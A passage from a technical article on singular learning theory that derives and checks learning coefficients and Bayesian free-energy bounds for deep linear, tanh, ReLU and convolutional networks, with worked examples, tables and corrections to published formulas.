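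The ratio σ/ℓ explains the selection rule. Before rounding to whole numbers, the optimal arrangement loses σ/ℓ − Δᵢ dimensions at each selected layer other than the narrowest. These losses add up to Δ₀, the total number of dimensions that must be lost. A layer with an excess width above σ/ℓ would have to lose a negative number of dimensions, so the rule excludes it. The integer a is the number of layers where we round the loss up.

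Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi work through a network with six layers and excess widths 7, 7, 8, 9, 12 and 13. We start with the two sevens, which sum to 14. The next width, 8, is below 14, so we select it, and the sum becomes 22 with ℓ = 2. Twice 9 is 18, which is below 22, so we also select 9, giving σ = 31 and ℓ = 3. Three times 12 is 36, which exceeds 31, so we stop. Since 31 = 3 × 10 + 1, a = 1 and θ = 3. The redundant units contribute 961/12 + 2/12 − 243/4 = 19.5 to λ, which is half the codimension, 39. If the layers with excess widths 12 and 13 are hidden layers, we could give each of them a million units without changing λ.

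When L = 2, the procedure reproduces the formulas for one hidden layer.

The order of the layers doesn't affect the redundant units' contribution. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi proved this and found it surprising, because the order does affect the number of parameters and the shape of the optimal set. For a true function of zero, a network with widths 2-2-3 has 10 parameters and one with widths 2-3-2 has 12, but both have λ = 2. For any true map, a narrow hidden layer has the same effect on λ in any position among the hidden layers. Moving it to the input or output would change m or n_out, and therefore the true map's own contribution.

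*Measuring Dead Directions* gives two other small cases where the true function is zero, with λ = 1.5 for widths 2-2-2 and λ = 2 for widths 3-2-2-3. Both values agree with the theorem. The paper also computes an upper bound that is easier to compute because it uses only the exponents of the monomials in K. This bound is 2 in both cases, which is exact for the 3-2-2-3 network but too high for the 2-2-2 network. Lau and colleagues used the theorem as the reference for numerical estimates in larger networks, with up to 100 million parameters.

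### When an extra layer lowers λ

Aoyagi concluded in 2025 that the learning coefficient decreases as the number of layers increases, and offered this as one theoretical reason why deep linear networks are effective. The claim is true if "decreases" includes staying the same.

An extra hidden layer never raises λ for a fixed true map. The number of conditions on the redundant units doesn't depend on the order of the excess widths, so we can count them as if the new layer came last. Whenever the old matrices multiply to zero, the longer product is also zero, whatever the new matrix is. The longer network therefore requires no more conditions than the shorter one.

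How much λ falls depends on the widths. The next table gives λ for networks with ten inputs, ten outputs and H units in every hidden layer, when the true map has rank 2.

| Matrices L | H = 5 | H = 10 | H = 15 | H = 17 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29 | 42 | 49 | 50 |
| 3 | 22.5 | 39.5 | 48.5 | 50 |
| 4 | 21.5 | 38 | 48.5 | 50 |
| 5 | 21 | 37.5 | 48.5 | 50 |
| 8 or more | 21 | 36 | 48.5 | 50 |

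Adding depth lowers λ most when the hidden layers are narrower than the input and output. With H = 5, a second hidden layer lowers λ from 29 to 22.5. The new matrix between the two hidden layers is only 5 × 5, and after we separate the true map, its redundant part is 3 × 3. Setting that part to zero takes 9 conditions, compared with 22 for the redundant units of the shallower network. However, these networks can't compute maps of rank above 5, so their λ is low partly because they can compute fewer functions.

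Depth has no effect on λ when the hidden layers are wide enough. From H = 17 onwards, losing a dimension at a hidden layer never adds less to λ than losing it in a direct map from inputs to outputs, so λ stays at its maximum of m·n_out/2, the same value as for ordinary regression, however many layers we add.

Depth also has no effect on λ once one layer has exactly r units, and λ then equals the true map's own contribution. In the example above, with hidden layers of two units, λ is 18 at every depth from L = 2 onward. If all layers have width H and the true map has full rank, λ is H²/2 at every depth. In both cases, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi's results imply that the optimal set is smooth.

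Depth has a tiny effect on λ in a network sized like a classifier. With 3,072 inputs, 10 outputs, a true map of rank 5 and 100 units in each hidden layer, λ is 7,930 with one hidden layer and 7,925 with five, and more layers do not lower it further. Going from one hidden layer to five raises half the parameter count from 154,100 to 174,100. The effect on λ is small because the output layer has five redundant units, so there are only five dimensions to lose. Spreading them over five matrices removes only ten of almost 16,000 conditions.

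Depth also does not stop λ from growing when the input and output layers widen together with the hidden layers. If every layer has width H and the true function is zero, which is as simple as a function can be, the floor is H(H + 1)/4, compared with H²/2 for regression. At H = 100, these values are 2,525 and 5,000. Even infinite depth only about halves λ, which still grows quadratically with width. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi similarly observe that the codimension depends mainly on width and is not very sensitive to depth.

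### What a lower λ means when the functions are the same

At H = 10, the networks with L = 1 and L = 8 compute the same functions, all 10 × 10 linear maps. For a map of rank 2, the eight-matrix network has λ = 36 instead of 50 because deepening, like widening, changes the prior over these maps. Multiplying more random matrices together makes nearly low-rank maps more common. The average prior density within distance δ of the true map grows like δ⁻²⁸ as δ shrinks, compared with δ⁻¹⁶ for the network with two matrices.

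A Bayesian learner benefits from this prior if the true map has low rank. With eight matrices of width 10, λ is 28.5 for a map of rank 0, 36 for rank 2, 45 for rank 5 and 50 for ranks 9 and 10. Almost every 10 × 10 matrix has rank 10, so for a typical map there is no benefit to leading order. If the true map has two large singular values (the factors by which it stretches space in different directions) and eight very small ones, its rank is 10 and λ is 50. The learner's error may still be below 50/n for a long time, until it has enough samples to distinguish the small values from zero.

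The advantage comes from the prior, and a statistician could get it without a deep network by putting the same prior directly on the 100 regression coefficients. A network with one hidden layer of two units would do better still, with λ = 18, but only if the statistician knew that two units were enough. The deep network doesn't require that knowledge, but its leading error for a map of rank 2 is twice as large.

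Gradient descent returns a single parameter instead of averaging over the posterior. Shimizu and Aoyagi, in *Singular Value Decomposition and Gradient Descent in Linear Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, note that training a multilayer linear network and training the equivalent single layer can lead to different solutions. We can't tell from λ alone which solution training will reach. As with one hidden layer, the local learning coefficient depends on that solution. For a rank-2 map and eight matrices of width 10, it can be as low as 36 or as high as 50.

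*From Global to Local* (2025) shows how to calculate the local learning coefficient at any optimal parameter of a deep linear network from the ranks of the products of consecutive matrices. It also cautions against extrapolating to other networks, whose learning coefficients can fall below half the codimension.

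## Tanh networks, where the coefficient grows with width

A one-hidden-layer tanh network without biases computes f(x) = Σ a_h tanh(b_h·x), where the sum runs over the H hidden units, b_h holds the m input weights of unit h, and a_h holds its n_out output weights. We take the true function to be zero, so every unit is redundant. A linear network with this true function has a λ of at most m·n_out/2, whatever its width. For tanh networks, λ grows without bound as we add units.

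### Exact values for one input and one output

Miki Aoyagi and Sumio Watanabe calculated λ exactly for m = n_out = 1 in 2005. If k is the integer part of √H, then

λ = (H + k² + k)/(4k + 2).

When H is a perfect square, this equals √H/2. Between perfect squares, λ rises linearly by 1/(4k + 2) per unit.

| Width H | λ | Half the codimension | Half the parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
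| 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.57 | 5 | 10 |
| 100 | 5 | 50 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

A single tanh unit has the same coefficient as the linear example abx, because a·tanh(bx) is small exactly when ab is small. Later units add much less to the coefficient. The 101st adds 1/42, whereas a two-parameter unit in a regular model adds 1.

The optimal set has codimension H because removing a unit from the function takes one condition, that its input weight or its output weight is zero. Two units can also cancel each other, but this takes two conditions, which is still one per unit. λ is smaller than half the codimension, H/2, by a factor of about √H. Counting conditions gave the exact answer for linear networks of any depth, but for a tanh network with 10,000 units it overestimates λ by a factor of about 100.

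The local learning coefficient equals H/2 at a typical optimal parameter. If all output weights are zero and the input weights are nonzero with different absolute values, K rises quadratically in all H output weights and stays at zero when only the input weights change. The coefficient is much lower, √H/2, at the point where all weights are zero. So a network with 100 units that computes the zero function can have a local coefficient from 5 to 50.

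### Why small input weights dominate

Because tanh is analytic, a unit with nonzero input and output weights always contributes to f, whereas a ReLU unit can be dead on an open set of weights. But a tanh unit with small input weights is nearly linear, and many such units together can represent little more than one can.

The Taylor series of tanh z is z − z³/3 + 2z⁵/15 − …, with odd powers only. With one input, the coefficient of x^(2p−1) in f is therefore a constant times

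s_p = Σ a_h b_h^(2p−1).

The network computes zero exactly when every s_p is zero. If the first H sums are zero, all later ones are too, so we can replace K by s₁² + … + s_H² without changing λ. The powers of the input weights form a Vandermonde matrix, which gives this family of singularities its name.

When the input weights have ordinary size, making f small imposes H conditions on the output weights, which gives the exponent H/2. We can get a smaller exponent by shrinking the input weights. Suppose we keep only the parameters with |b_h| ≤ n^(−t) for every unit, where n is the sample size and we choose t > 0 later. This restriction has two effects on the marginal likelihood.

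Shrinking H weights reduces the prior volume by a factor of n^(−Ht), which adds Ht to the exponent. It also shrinks the Taylor terms, so the sum s_p has size at most n^(−(2p−1)t). At sample size n, s_p only needs to be below about n^(−1/2), which already holds if (2p − 1)t is at least 1/2. Otherwise the output weights must reduce s_p by a further factor of n^(1/2 − (2p−1)t), which adds 1/2 − (2p − 1)t to the exponent.

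The first h odd numbers add up to h², so h Taylor conditions add h/2 − h²t in total. This expression is largest at h = 1/(4t), after which further terms are negligible, and its value there is 1/(16t). Discarding parameters can only raise the free energy, so

λ ≤ Ht + 1/(16t).

The right-hand side is smallest at t = 1/(4√H), where both terms equal √H/4. The bound is then √H/2.

For H = 100, t = 1/40, and ten Taylor terms still matter, from x up to x¹⁹. Shrinking the input weights adds 2.5 to the exponent and the ten conditions add another 2.5, for a total of 5. With 10,000 samples the restriction is only |b_h| ≤ 0.79, so successive Taylor terms are only weakly separated. The separation becomes sharp only for much larger n.

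Treating h as continuous makes the bound slightly too high at widths between perfect squares. If we require h to be an integer, the best choice is t = 1/(4k + 2), and the bound becomes (H + k² + k)/(4k + 2), which equals λ at every width. The region with small input weights therefore contains enough of the low-error region to give the right exponent. Proving that no other region gives a smaller exponent required Aoyagi and Watanabe's resolution of the singularity.

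A linear activation has only the first Taylor term, so with one input and one output λ is at most 1/2. If we replaced tanh z with the cubic polynomial z − z³/3, two coefficients would have to vanish for the network to compute the zero function, and the upper bound would be 1. Each further Taylor term raises the bound by 1/2. Since tanh has infinitely many terms, the extra units in a wider network can always vary one more coefficient independently, so more coefficients must vanish to give the zero function.

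### More outputs and nonzero true functions

Aoyagi (2008), in *Log canonical threshold of Vandermonde matrix type singularities and learning theory*, gives exact values for one input and any number of outputs. With k now the integer part of √(H/n_out), the coefficient for the zero function is

λ = [H + n_out(k² + k)]/(4k + 2),

or about √(H·n_out)/2. With fewer hidden units than outputs, k is zero and λ = H/2. It is then cheapest to set every input weight to zero.

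The theorem also covers activations with both even and odd Taylor terms, such as e^z − 1. A network with these units has more conditions to satisfy for the same range of powers, and with one output λ grows like √(H/2) instead of (√H)/2. For 100 units the exact value is 6.8, compared with 5 for tanh.

If the true function is not zero, the units that represent it make their own contribution. Watanabe (2001), in *Learning efficiency of redundant neural networks in Bayesian estimation*, proved for any number of inputs and outputs that λ is at most

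½[H*(m + n_out) + R],

where H* is the number of hidden units in the true network and R depends only on m, n_out and the number of redundant units. R is far smaller than the number of redundant parameters, but it still grows with the width.

For one input, Aoyagi's formulas show which input weights the redundant units cluster around. The learning coefficients of clusters around different input weights add, so we can compare the possible clusters. With one output, a single redundant unit adds 1/2 to λ if its weights are near zero, but only 1/4 if it duplicates a true unit, because the two units can then split the output weight between them. Duplication still adds less to λ when there are a few redundant units. With ten or more, putting them all near zero adds less, because the expansion there has only odd powers, while an expansion around a nonzero input weight includes every power.

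If the true function needs only three of a network's 103 units, λ is therefore 3 + 5 = 8, whereas half the parameter count is 103. With 10,000 redundant units instead of 100, λ would be 53, and the redundant units would contribute 50 of that.

### Several inputs

With m inputs, the Taylor series of f has one coefficient for each monomial of odd degree in x₁, …, x_m. There are m linear monomials and m(m + 1)(m + 2)/6 cubic ones, and the number rises rapidly with degree. The argument about shrinking input weights still works, but there are now many more conditions at each degree.

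Watanabe's 2001 proof keeps track of these conditions with a quantity he calls the growing index, Δ(h). List all monomials of odd degree, lowest degree first, and give each a weight of twice its degree. Δ(h) is the total weight of the first h. For one input the weights are 2, 6, 10 and so on, so Δ(h) = 2h². The general bound is λ ≤ Λ, where

Λ = min over t of { Hmt + (n_out/2) · max over h of [h − Δ(h)t] }.

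The two parts mean the same as before, except that there are now Hm input weights to shrink and each Taylor condition applies separately to every output.

In July 2026 Watanabe worked out how Λ behaves when H is much larger than m and n_out. The number of monomials up to degree D grows like D^m, and the degrees that matter are those below about 1/(2t). The Taylor conditions therefore cost an amount proportional to n_out/t^m. Balancing this against the cost Hmt makes t proportional to (n_out/H)^(1/(m+1)), which gives

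λ ≤ α(m) · H^(m/(m+1)) · n_out^(1/(m+1)).

The constant α(m) is √2/2 for one input and about 1.26 for two, and it tends to e/2 ≈ 1.36 as m grows. These constants are larger than the derivation requires; for one input, the minimisation above gives 1/2. The proof depends only on which Taylor coefficients are nonzero, so it applies to any odd activation whose odd Taylor coefficients are all nonzero.

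For two inputs, one output and 1,000 hidden units, the definition of Λ gives 68.3 and the large-H formula gives 126. Both are far below half the parameter count, which is 1,500, but the reduction is proportionally smaller than with one input, where 1,000 units have λ = 15.8.

As the number of inputs m increases, the exponent m/(m + 1) approaches 1. Doubling the width multiplies the bound by 1.41 for one input (exponent 1/2), 1.59 for two (2/3), 1.88 for ten (10/11) and 1.99 for a hundred (100/101). So although the bound is sublinear, it is almost proportional to the width for networks with inputs of realistic size.

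### Lower bounds for several inputs

The bounds for m above 1 are only upper bounds, so the true growth could be slower. In 2008 Aoyagi reported explicit values for general numbers of inputs and outputs, but only for networks with at most two hidden units. In 2025 Aoyagi still described the results for this family of singularities as "exact values or bounded values". Kurumadani shows that an upper bound of the same kind can be strictly too high when the activation is linear and there are two or more inputs, so a match at one input doesn't guarantee a match at several. Neither his 2026 paper nor Watanabe's gives a lower bound of order H^(m/(m+1)).

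We can derive weaker lower bounds by comparing the tanh network with simpler ones. For these comparisons, which are our own, we assume that the weights are bounded and the inputs fill a region around zero, such as a cube.

Setting every input except x₁ to zero leaves a one-input tanh network with the same output weights. For analytic networks, the error on this slice is at most a constant times K(w) near every optimal parameter. When the full network's error is small, the one-input network's error is too, so the low-error region shrinks at least as fast as it does for one input. Therefore λ is at least [H + n_out(k² + k)]/(4k + 2), the exact value for one input. For any number of inputs, λ then grows without limit, at least as fast as √(H·n_out)/2.

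The second comparison uses the slope of f at x = 0, which is the matrix Σ a_h b_hᵀ. This matrix is the product AB in a linear network of the same shape. By the same reasoning, a small error forces the slope to be small, so λ is at least the linear network's coefficient. That coefficient is m·n_out/2 when H ≥ m + n_out.

In the example with two inputs, one output and 1,000 units, these arguments put λ between 15.8 and 68.3. With more inputs the range is much wider.

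### Training the first layer or freezing it

Watanabe derived the 2026 theorem to compare two ways of using a wide network. In one, the learner infers all the weights. In the other, the input weights are drawn at random and then fixed, and the learner infers only the output weights. In that case f is a linear combination of H fixed functions, which are linearly independent with probability one, so the model is regular and has λ = H·n_out/2.

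Training the first layer adds Hm parameters but can't raise the coefficient and usually lowers it. With one input, one output and 10,000 units, λ is 5,000 for the frozen network and 50 for the trained one. The coefficient falls because the Bayesian learner averages over input weights instead of fixing them at a typical random draw. Most of the posterior probability in that average goes to parameters with small input weights, where the zero function is easy to represent.

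Part of this comparison holds for any network, any true distribution and any sample size. The free energy with frozen weights, averaged over the random draws, is at least the free energy with trained weights. This follows from Jensen's inequality, since minus the logarithm of an average is at most the average of minus the logarithm. This bound doesn't imply that the trained network predicts better at every sample size, which would also require that the gap between the two free energies never narrow as n grows.

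Watanabe uses the result to argue against treating all wide networks as kernel regression, which combines fixed functions. Some infinite-width theories justify this treatment by assuming that the weights stay close to their starting values during training. His comparison shows that inferring the input weights makes a difference at any finite width, but it covers only the effect of redundant units. The two kinds of network also differ in how well they approximate a complicated function and in the error from estimating the units they need, and he considers this error difficult to compare directly.

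The value H·n_out/2 for the frozen network also holds only for large samples. The fixed functions overlap heavily, so some combinations of them barely change the output. A combination with mean square ν adds its full 1/(2n) per output only once n is much larger than 1/ν. For smooth functions like tanh, ν is tiny for many combinations, so a frozen network with 10,000 units behaves as if it had far fewer until n is very large.

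### A check of the published example

To illustrate the theorem, Watanabe takes m = n_out = 100 and H = 10,000. The frozen network has a leading error of 500,000/n. Watanabe gives an upper bound of about 13,737/n for the trained network, which would be a 36-fold reduction.

The number 13,737 comes from the large-H formula, which needs more than 10,000 hidden units to apply. We calculated Λ from its definition and got 170,000.

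With 100 inputs there are 100 linear monomials and 100 · 101 · 102/6 = 171,700 cubic ones. At t = 1/6, the cubic and higher terms are negligible. Shrinking the million input weights adds 1,000,000/6 ≈ 166,667 to the total. Each linear monomial adds 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3 for each of the 100 outputs, so the 100 linear monomials add 10,000/3 ≈ 3,333. The total is 170,000.

No other t gives a lower total. Increasing t reduces the linear terms by at most 10,000 per unit of t but adds 1,000,000 per unit on the input weights. Decreasing t brings back the cubic conditions. A network with 10,000 units can satisfy at most 10,000 separate conditions per output, so at most 9,900 can be cubic. Even these add 2,970,000 per unit of decrease, nearly three times the reduction on the input weights. Kurumadani's formula, which counts the same conditions differently, also gives 170,000.

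The large-H derivation instead chooses t ≈ 0.012 and replaces the list of monomials with a smooth approximation. Under that approximation, all the Taylor conditions together contribute about 124, but at this t the linear conditions alone actually contribute almost 4,900. The approximation is accurate only when many different degrees matter, and here only one matters at the best choice of t.

The next table compares the two calculations at several widths, again with 100 inputs and 100 outputs.

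| Width H | Large-H formula | Λ from its definition | Frozen first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,400 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| 10,000 | 13,700 | 170,000 | 500,000 |
| 100,000 | 134,000 | 1,670,000 | 5,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,310,000 | 13,438,000 | 50,000,000 |

At H = 1,000, the formula's value is too low to be an upper bound, because comparison with a linear network shows that λ is at least 5,000. At H = 10,000, the same comparison puts λ between 5,000 and 170,000. The true value could be below 13,737, but the theorem doesn't prove this. It does prove that training the first layer reduces the leading error to at most about a third of the frozen network's.

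This correction does not change the exponent m/(m + 1), because the exponent describes the limit of large H for a fixed number of inputs. With 100 inputs, however, Λ approaches that limit only at very large widths. Between 100 and about 515,000 hidden units, Λ rises linearly by 16.7 per unit, compared with 50 for the frozen network. The slope then drops to 10 until H reaches about 460 million. Even at that width, Λ is about 4.6 billion, eight times the value from the large-H formula.

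## ReLU networks, where redundant units can be switched off

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) computes max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias. A unit is dead if z is negative for every possible input, and it therefore always outputs zero, even after any small change to its weights. Practitioners try to avoid dead units because gradient descent can't revive them. In Bayesian learning, though, dead units keep λ low. All their weights can vary without changing the function, so these units impose no conditions.

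A hidden unit max(0, bx + c) with one input x between −1 and 1 is dead, meaning it outputs zero for every x, whenever c < −|b|. If b and c each range from −1 to 1, this happens on a quarter of the square. If the true function is zero and the network has H such units and no output bias, at least a fraction 4^(−H) of the parameter region computes the zero function exactly. Under a uniform prior, V(ε) never falls below this fraction, so λ = 0 at every width. In the tanh networks above, λ grew without limit for the same true function. The fraction 4^(−H) is tiny for a wide network, but it affects only the constant term of the free energy.

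### The bound for deep networks

Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, extended this idea to nonzero true functions and any number of layers. They assume that the true function is a ReLU network with biases and that the learner is at least as deep. Each hidden layer of the true network must have a counterpart in the learner that is at least as wide, and any extra hidden layers in the learner must be at least as wide as the true network's last hidden layer. The proof also requires inputs with a finite mean square and a prior that is positive on the relevant parameters.

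Let d* be the number of weights and biases in the true network. The theorem states that

F(n) ≤ nS + B log n + C,

where C doesn't depend on n. If the inputs are bounded, or if they are all nonnegative, then B = d*/2. For general inputs,

B = d*/2 + ½H₂*(H₁ − H₁*).

Here H₁ and H₁* are the widths of the first hidden layer in the learner and the true network, and H₂* is the width of the true network's next layer. That next layer is the output layer if the true network has only one hidden layer. (The paper's text describes the longer formula as half the true parameter count, but the description fits the shorter one.)

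For bounded inputs, such as pixel intensities (which are also nonnegative), B doesn't depend on the learner's width or depth. For general inputs, B still doesn't depend on depth, but it grows with the width of the first hidden layer.

A true network with one input, five hidden units and one output has five input weights, five hidden biases, five output weights and one output bias, so d* = 16. The next table gives B for learners with one hidden layer.

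| Learner's width H | Half the parameter count | B, bounded inputs | B, general inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 1,500.5 | 8 | 505.5 |
| 2,000 | 3,000.5 | 8 | 1,005.5 |

At H = 1,000 there are 995 redundant units, and each adds ½ to B if the inputs are general. With another hidden layer of 1,000 units, half the learner's parameter count rises to about 502,000, but B is still 8 for bounded inputs.

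### Counting the parameters that must be accurate

Like Watanabe's bound for tanh networks, the proof keeps only a convenient region W of parameter space. Its starting point is the inequality

F(n) ≤ nS − log ∫_W exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw.

This inequality holds for every n. The true free energy contains the random training loss instead of its average K, but by Jensen's inequality the randomness can only lower the expected free energy.

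We now repeat the tube argument with 1/n in place of ε. If q parameters must lie within 1/√n of some target to keep K of order 1/n, and the others can range over intervals of fixed length, the coefficient of log n is q/2. We still need to find a region where q is small.

The units that represent the true function must have roughly the right weights and biases, which Nagayasu and Watanabe keep within 1/√n of their true values.

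Beyond the first hidden layer, every unit's inputs are outputs of other ReLU units, so they are never negative. A redundant unit with negative incoming weights and a negative bias therefore always outputs zero (it is "dead"), whatever the exact values of those weights. Its weights into the true units can take any value because they multiply zero. The same choice works in the first hidden layer if the network's inputs are nonnegative. If the inputs are only bounded, the bias must be negative enough relative to the input weights, as in the example with c < −|b|.

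Extra layers need a different treatment, because a layer in which every unit is dead would block the signal. The proof places the extra layers just before the output layer and keeps the units that carry the signal in their linear range. The signal arriving at an extra layer is nonnegative, so if the weights among these units form the identity matrix plus small positive numbers, and their biases are positive, then every weighted sum is positive and ReLU leaves it unchanged. The layer therefore multiplies the signal by an invertible matrix and adds a constant, and the output layer can undo both operations.

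With a single signal z, the extra layer might produce 1.1z + 0.3. If the true output is a*z + b*, the learner's output weight must be a*/1.1 and its output bias must be b* − 0.3a*/1.1. The values 1.1 and 0.3 can vary freely as long as the output layer compensates. Only the output weight and bias have to be accurate, and the true network has the same number of output parameters. For the same reason, an invertible matrix in a deep linear network imposes no conditions.

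In total, q = d*. The proof that K is small enough on W uses the fact that ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors. Weight errors of size 1/√n therefore change the output by at most a constant times (‖x‖ + 1)/√n, and the mean square of this change is of order 1/n.

A tanh unit can't imitate either construction, because it can't be dead and is not exactly linear on any interval.

We can improve the bound slightly without changing the argument. Multiplying a hidden unit's input weights and bias by a positive number s and dividing its output weights by s leaves the function unchanged. The region W can therefore include a range of scales for each true hidden unit, which removes one condition per unit. In the example with five true units, q falls from 16 to 11 and the bound from 8 to 5.5. So d*/2 is not sharp even when the learner has no redundant units.

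### Inputs of unlimited size

If a single input can take arbitrarily large positive and negative values, a redundant first-layer unit with b ≠ 0 can't be switched off for all inputs, because bx + c is positive for some x. Nagayasu and Watanabe instead keep the unit's outgoing weights to the next layer's true units within 1/√n of zero. This takes H₂* conditions per redundant unit and produces the extra term in B.

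For Gaussian inputs, the extra term is unnecessary. We can keep the bias below −½ and the input weight below a small number t instead of restricting the output weights. The unit is then active only when |x| exceeds 1/(2t), which happens with probability roughly exp(−1/(8t²)). Choosing t = 1/√(8 log n) makes this probability about 1/n, and the unit's contribution to K is small enough.

The prior volume shrinks by a factor of t for each redundant unit. Since t falls only like 1/√(log n), this adds a multiple of log log n to the free energy but doesn't change the coefficient of log n. In the example with H = 1,000 and standard Gaussian inputs, the coefficient is therefore at most 8 rather than 505.5. The log log n terms can still be substantial. At n = 10⁶, each redundant unit adds about 2.4 to the bound on the free energy, compared with 6.9 if we restrict its output weight.

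Heavier tails in the input distribution raise the bound that this construction gives. If the probability that |x| exceeds R falls like R⁻⁴, then t has to shrink like n^(−1/4), and each redundant unit adds ¼ to the bound. This is half of what the theorem adds, but the bound still grows linearly with width. These calculations give only upper bounds, so they don't prove that λ itself grows.

Small input weights also help when the true network has one hidden layer and the learner has several. In that case, the region defined in the paper lets active redundant units feed into the extra layers, which can corrupt the signal.

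### Why the theorem concerns free energy

Watanabe's formula for F(n) assumes that K is analytic. With ReLU, K may not be analytic, and in the opening example it isn't. Nagayasu and Watanabe therefore couldn't use resolution of singularities and instead bounded the free energy directly.

If the free energy has a leading term λ log n, their inequality implies that λ ≤ B, but it doesn't prove that the free energy has this form. In simple cases we can check the volume rule by hand and read off the exponent, as we did for the zero function.

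The generalization error requires a further assumption. Since G(n) = F(n+1) − F(n) − S, an upper bound on F does not limit each individual increase. Nagayasu and Watanabe conclude that G(n) ≤ B/n + o(1/n) only if G(n) has an asymptotic expansion. Without that assumption, we can still add up the errors:

G(0) + G(1) + … + G(n−1) = F(n) − nS ≤ B log n + C.

Therefore, nG(n) can't stay above any fixed number larger than B for all large n. It could exceed B at some sample sizes, as long as it is lower at others.

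Nagayasu and Watanabe also point out that the same inequality holds for a true function that no ReLU network computes exactly, provided some network approximates it with an error K of smaller order than 1/n. This condition may be easy to satisfy for a fixed dataset, but as n grows the approximation has to improve, which usually requires a larger network. That network's parameter count replaces d*, so B is no longer a constant.

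### Convolutional networks with and without skip connections

In a convolutional network, each filter computes a weighted sum over a small patch of an image and repeats this at every position. A skip connection adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023) proved bounds for networks with 3 × 3 filters and bounded inputs in *Free Energy of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Network with Skip Connection*. After the convolutional layers, these networks average each filter's output over the image and pass the averages through fully connected layers to a softmax that outputs class probabilities.

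Redundant filters and redundant fully connected layers add nothing to either bound. The two bounds differ only in how they depend on redundant convolutional layers:

- With skip connections, the coefficient of log n is at most d*/2.
- Without skip connections, each redundant convolutional layer adds ½(9h + 1)h, where h is the number of filters in the last convolutional layer of the true network.

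For h = 64, each layer adds 18,464. The theorem as printed uses the learner's number of filters in place of h, but the proof and the paper's numerical results use the true network's number. The paper's conclusion also swaps the two kinds of network in one sentence.

The extra term appears because a later layer can't generally undo a convolution. A fully connected layer can apply any invertible matrix close to the identity, since the next layer can apply the inverse. A 3 × 3 filter mixes neighbouring pixels, and its inverse is usually not a 3 × 3 filter. The proof therefore requires each redundant layer to copy its input, with all (9h + 1)h relevant weights and biases accurate to 1/√n.

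This requirement is stricter than necessary. The centre weights of the filters combine channels at each pixel without mixing neighbouring pixels. If these weights form a matrix with positive entries that is close to the identity, and the biases are positive, the first fully connected layer can undo the effect of both. Only the eight surrounding weights of each filter have to be close to zero, so each redundant layer imposes 8h² conditions, and the bound still grows with every such layer.

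With skip connections, a redundant block doesn't have to copy the signal, because the skip connection carries it to the next block. All units in the block's inner layers can be dead, so the convolutional branch adds at most a constant, and the block's weights can then vary freely. The paper gives the block's last layer negative biases, which would subtract from the signal. Positive biases on the channels that carry the signal avoid this problem, and the first fully connected layer can remove the constant they add.

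This argument needs at least two convolutional layers in each block. If a skip connection spans only one layer, that layer's filters act directly on the signal, and there is no inner layer to switch off.

Nagayasu and Watanabe tested their bounds on 4 × 4 images with two classes. The true network had one convolutional layer with two filters, and the networks they fitted had four filters per layer. They sampled from the posterior with Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to gradient steps, and averaged the test error over ten runs.

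| Convolutional layers | Skip connections | Half the parameter count | Bound | n × test error (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 25 | 13 | 16.0 (1.9) |
| 2 | No | 99 | 32 | 10.0 (0.9) |
| 3 | No | 173 | 51 | 58.4 (2.3) |
| 2 | Yes | 99 | 13 | 11.4 (2.3) |
| 3 | Yes | 173 | 13 | 15.6 (1.2) |

All five errors are well below half the parameter count. Three exceed the bound, which can happen at finite n because the bound applies only in the limit of large n. The sampler may also have been inaccurate. Without skip connections, the network with two convolutional layers did better than the one with a single layer, and Nagayasu and Watanabe attribute this to poor convergence.

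Skip connections reduced the error by almost three quarters in the three-layer networks. But each skip connection in the experiment spanned a single layer, so the argument about switching off blocks doesn't explain the reduction. The bound of 13 is unproven for these networks.

### A formula based on linear networks

For networks with one hidden layer, Aoyagi proposed an exact formula in 2025. At a given optimal parameter, each hidden unit is active on part of the input space, and the boundary of that part is the set where its weighted sum is zero. These boundaries divide the input space into regions, and within each region the network is a linear function plus a constant. Aoyagi removes the dead units and divides the others into groups. The formula, for a network without output biases, is

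λ = Σ λ_lin(m + 1, H_i, n_out, r_i),

where the sum runs over the groups. We read a group as the units that are active on the same inputs. λ_lin is the exact coefficient of a linear network with m + 1 inputs, H_i hidden units, n_out outputs and a true map of rank r_i. The additional input is the constant 1, which multiplies the hidden biases. The formula also allows some groups to have fewer outputs.

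In the example with five true units, suppose that each true unit has its own boundary inside the range of the inputs and that the other 995 units are dead. Each true unit then forms its own group and contributes λ_lin(2, 1, 1, 1) = 1. The sum is 5, and an output bias raises it to 5.5. This agrees with the improved upper bound and is the correct value at these parameters.

The derivation treats the regions as fixed when the weights change. For a single unit with its own boundary, this doesn't affect K to leading order. If the boundary moves from p to p + δ, the unit's output changes by an amount proportional to δ everywhere on the active side, so K changes by order δ². The error in the strip between the old and new boundaries is also at most of order δ, but the strip has width δ, so it contributes only order δ³ to K.

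### Units that share a boundary

The strip does matter when two units share a boundary. Suppose that the true function is max(0, x) on the interval from −1 to 1, and that the learner represents it as

s₁ max(0, x − p₁) + s₂ max(0, x − p₂),

with p₁ = p₂ = 0, positive s₁ and s₂, and s₁ + s₂ = 1. The formula puts both units in one group and gives λ_lin(2, 2, 1, 1) = 1. This corresponds to two conditions, s₁ + s₂ = 1 and s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ = 0, which ensure that the function is correct to the right of both boundaries.

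These conditions don't make the function correct everywhere. If s₁ = s₂ = ½, p₁ = −g and p₂ = g, both conditions hold, but at x = 0 the network outputs g/2 instead of zero. The error is confined to the interval from −g to g, and the integral of its square is g³/6. K is therefore below ε only if g is at most of order ε^(1/3), which adds ⅓ to the exponent and makes the local learning coefficient 4/3 instead of 1.

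Aoyagi's proof includes only regions with positive volume, so it omits the region between −g and g, which has zero width at the optimal parameter. At nearby parameters, this region contributes the largest remaining error. Each further duplicate of the same unit adds ⅓, while the formula's value stays at 1. With m inputs, each duplicate adds m/3.

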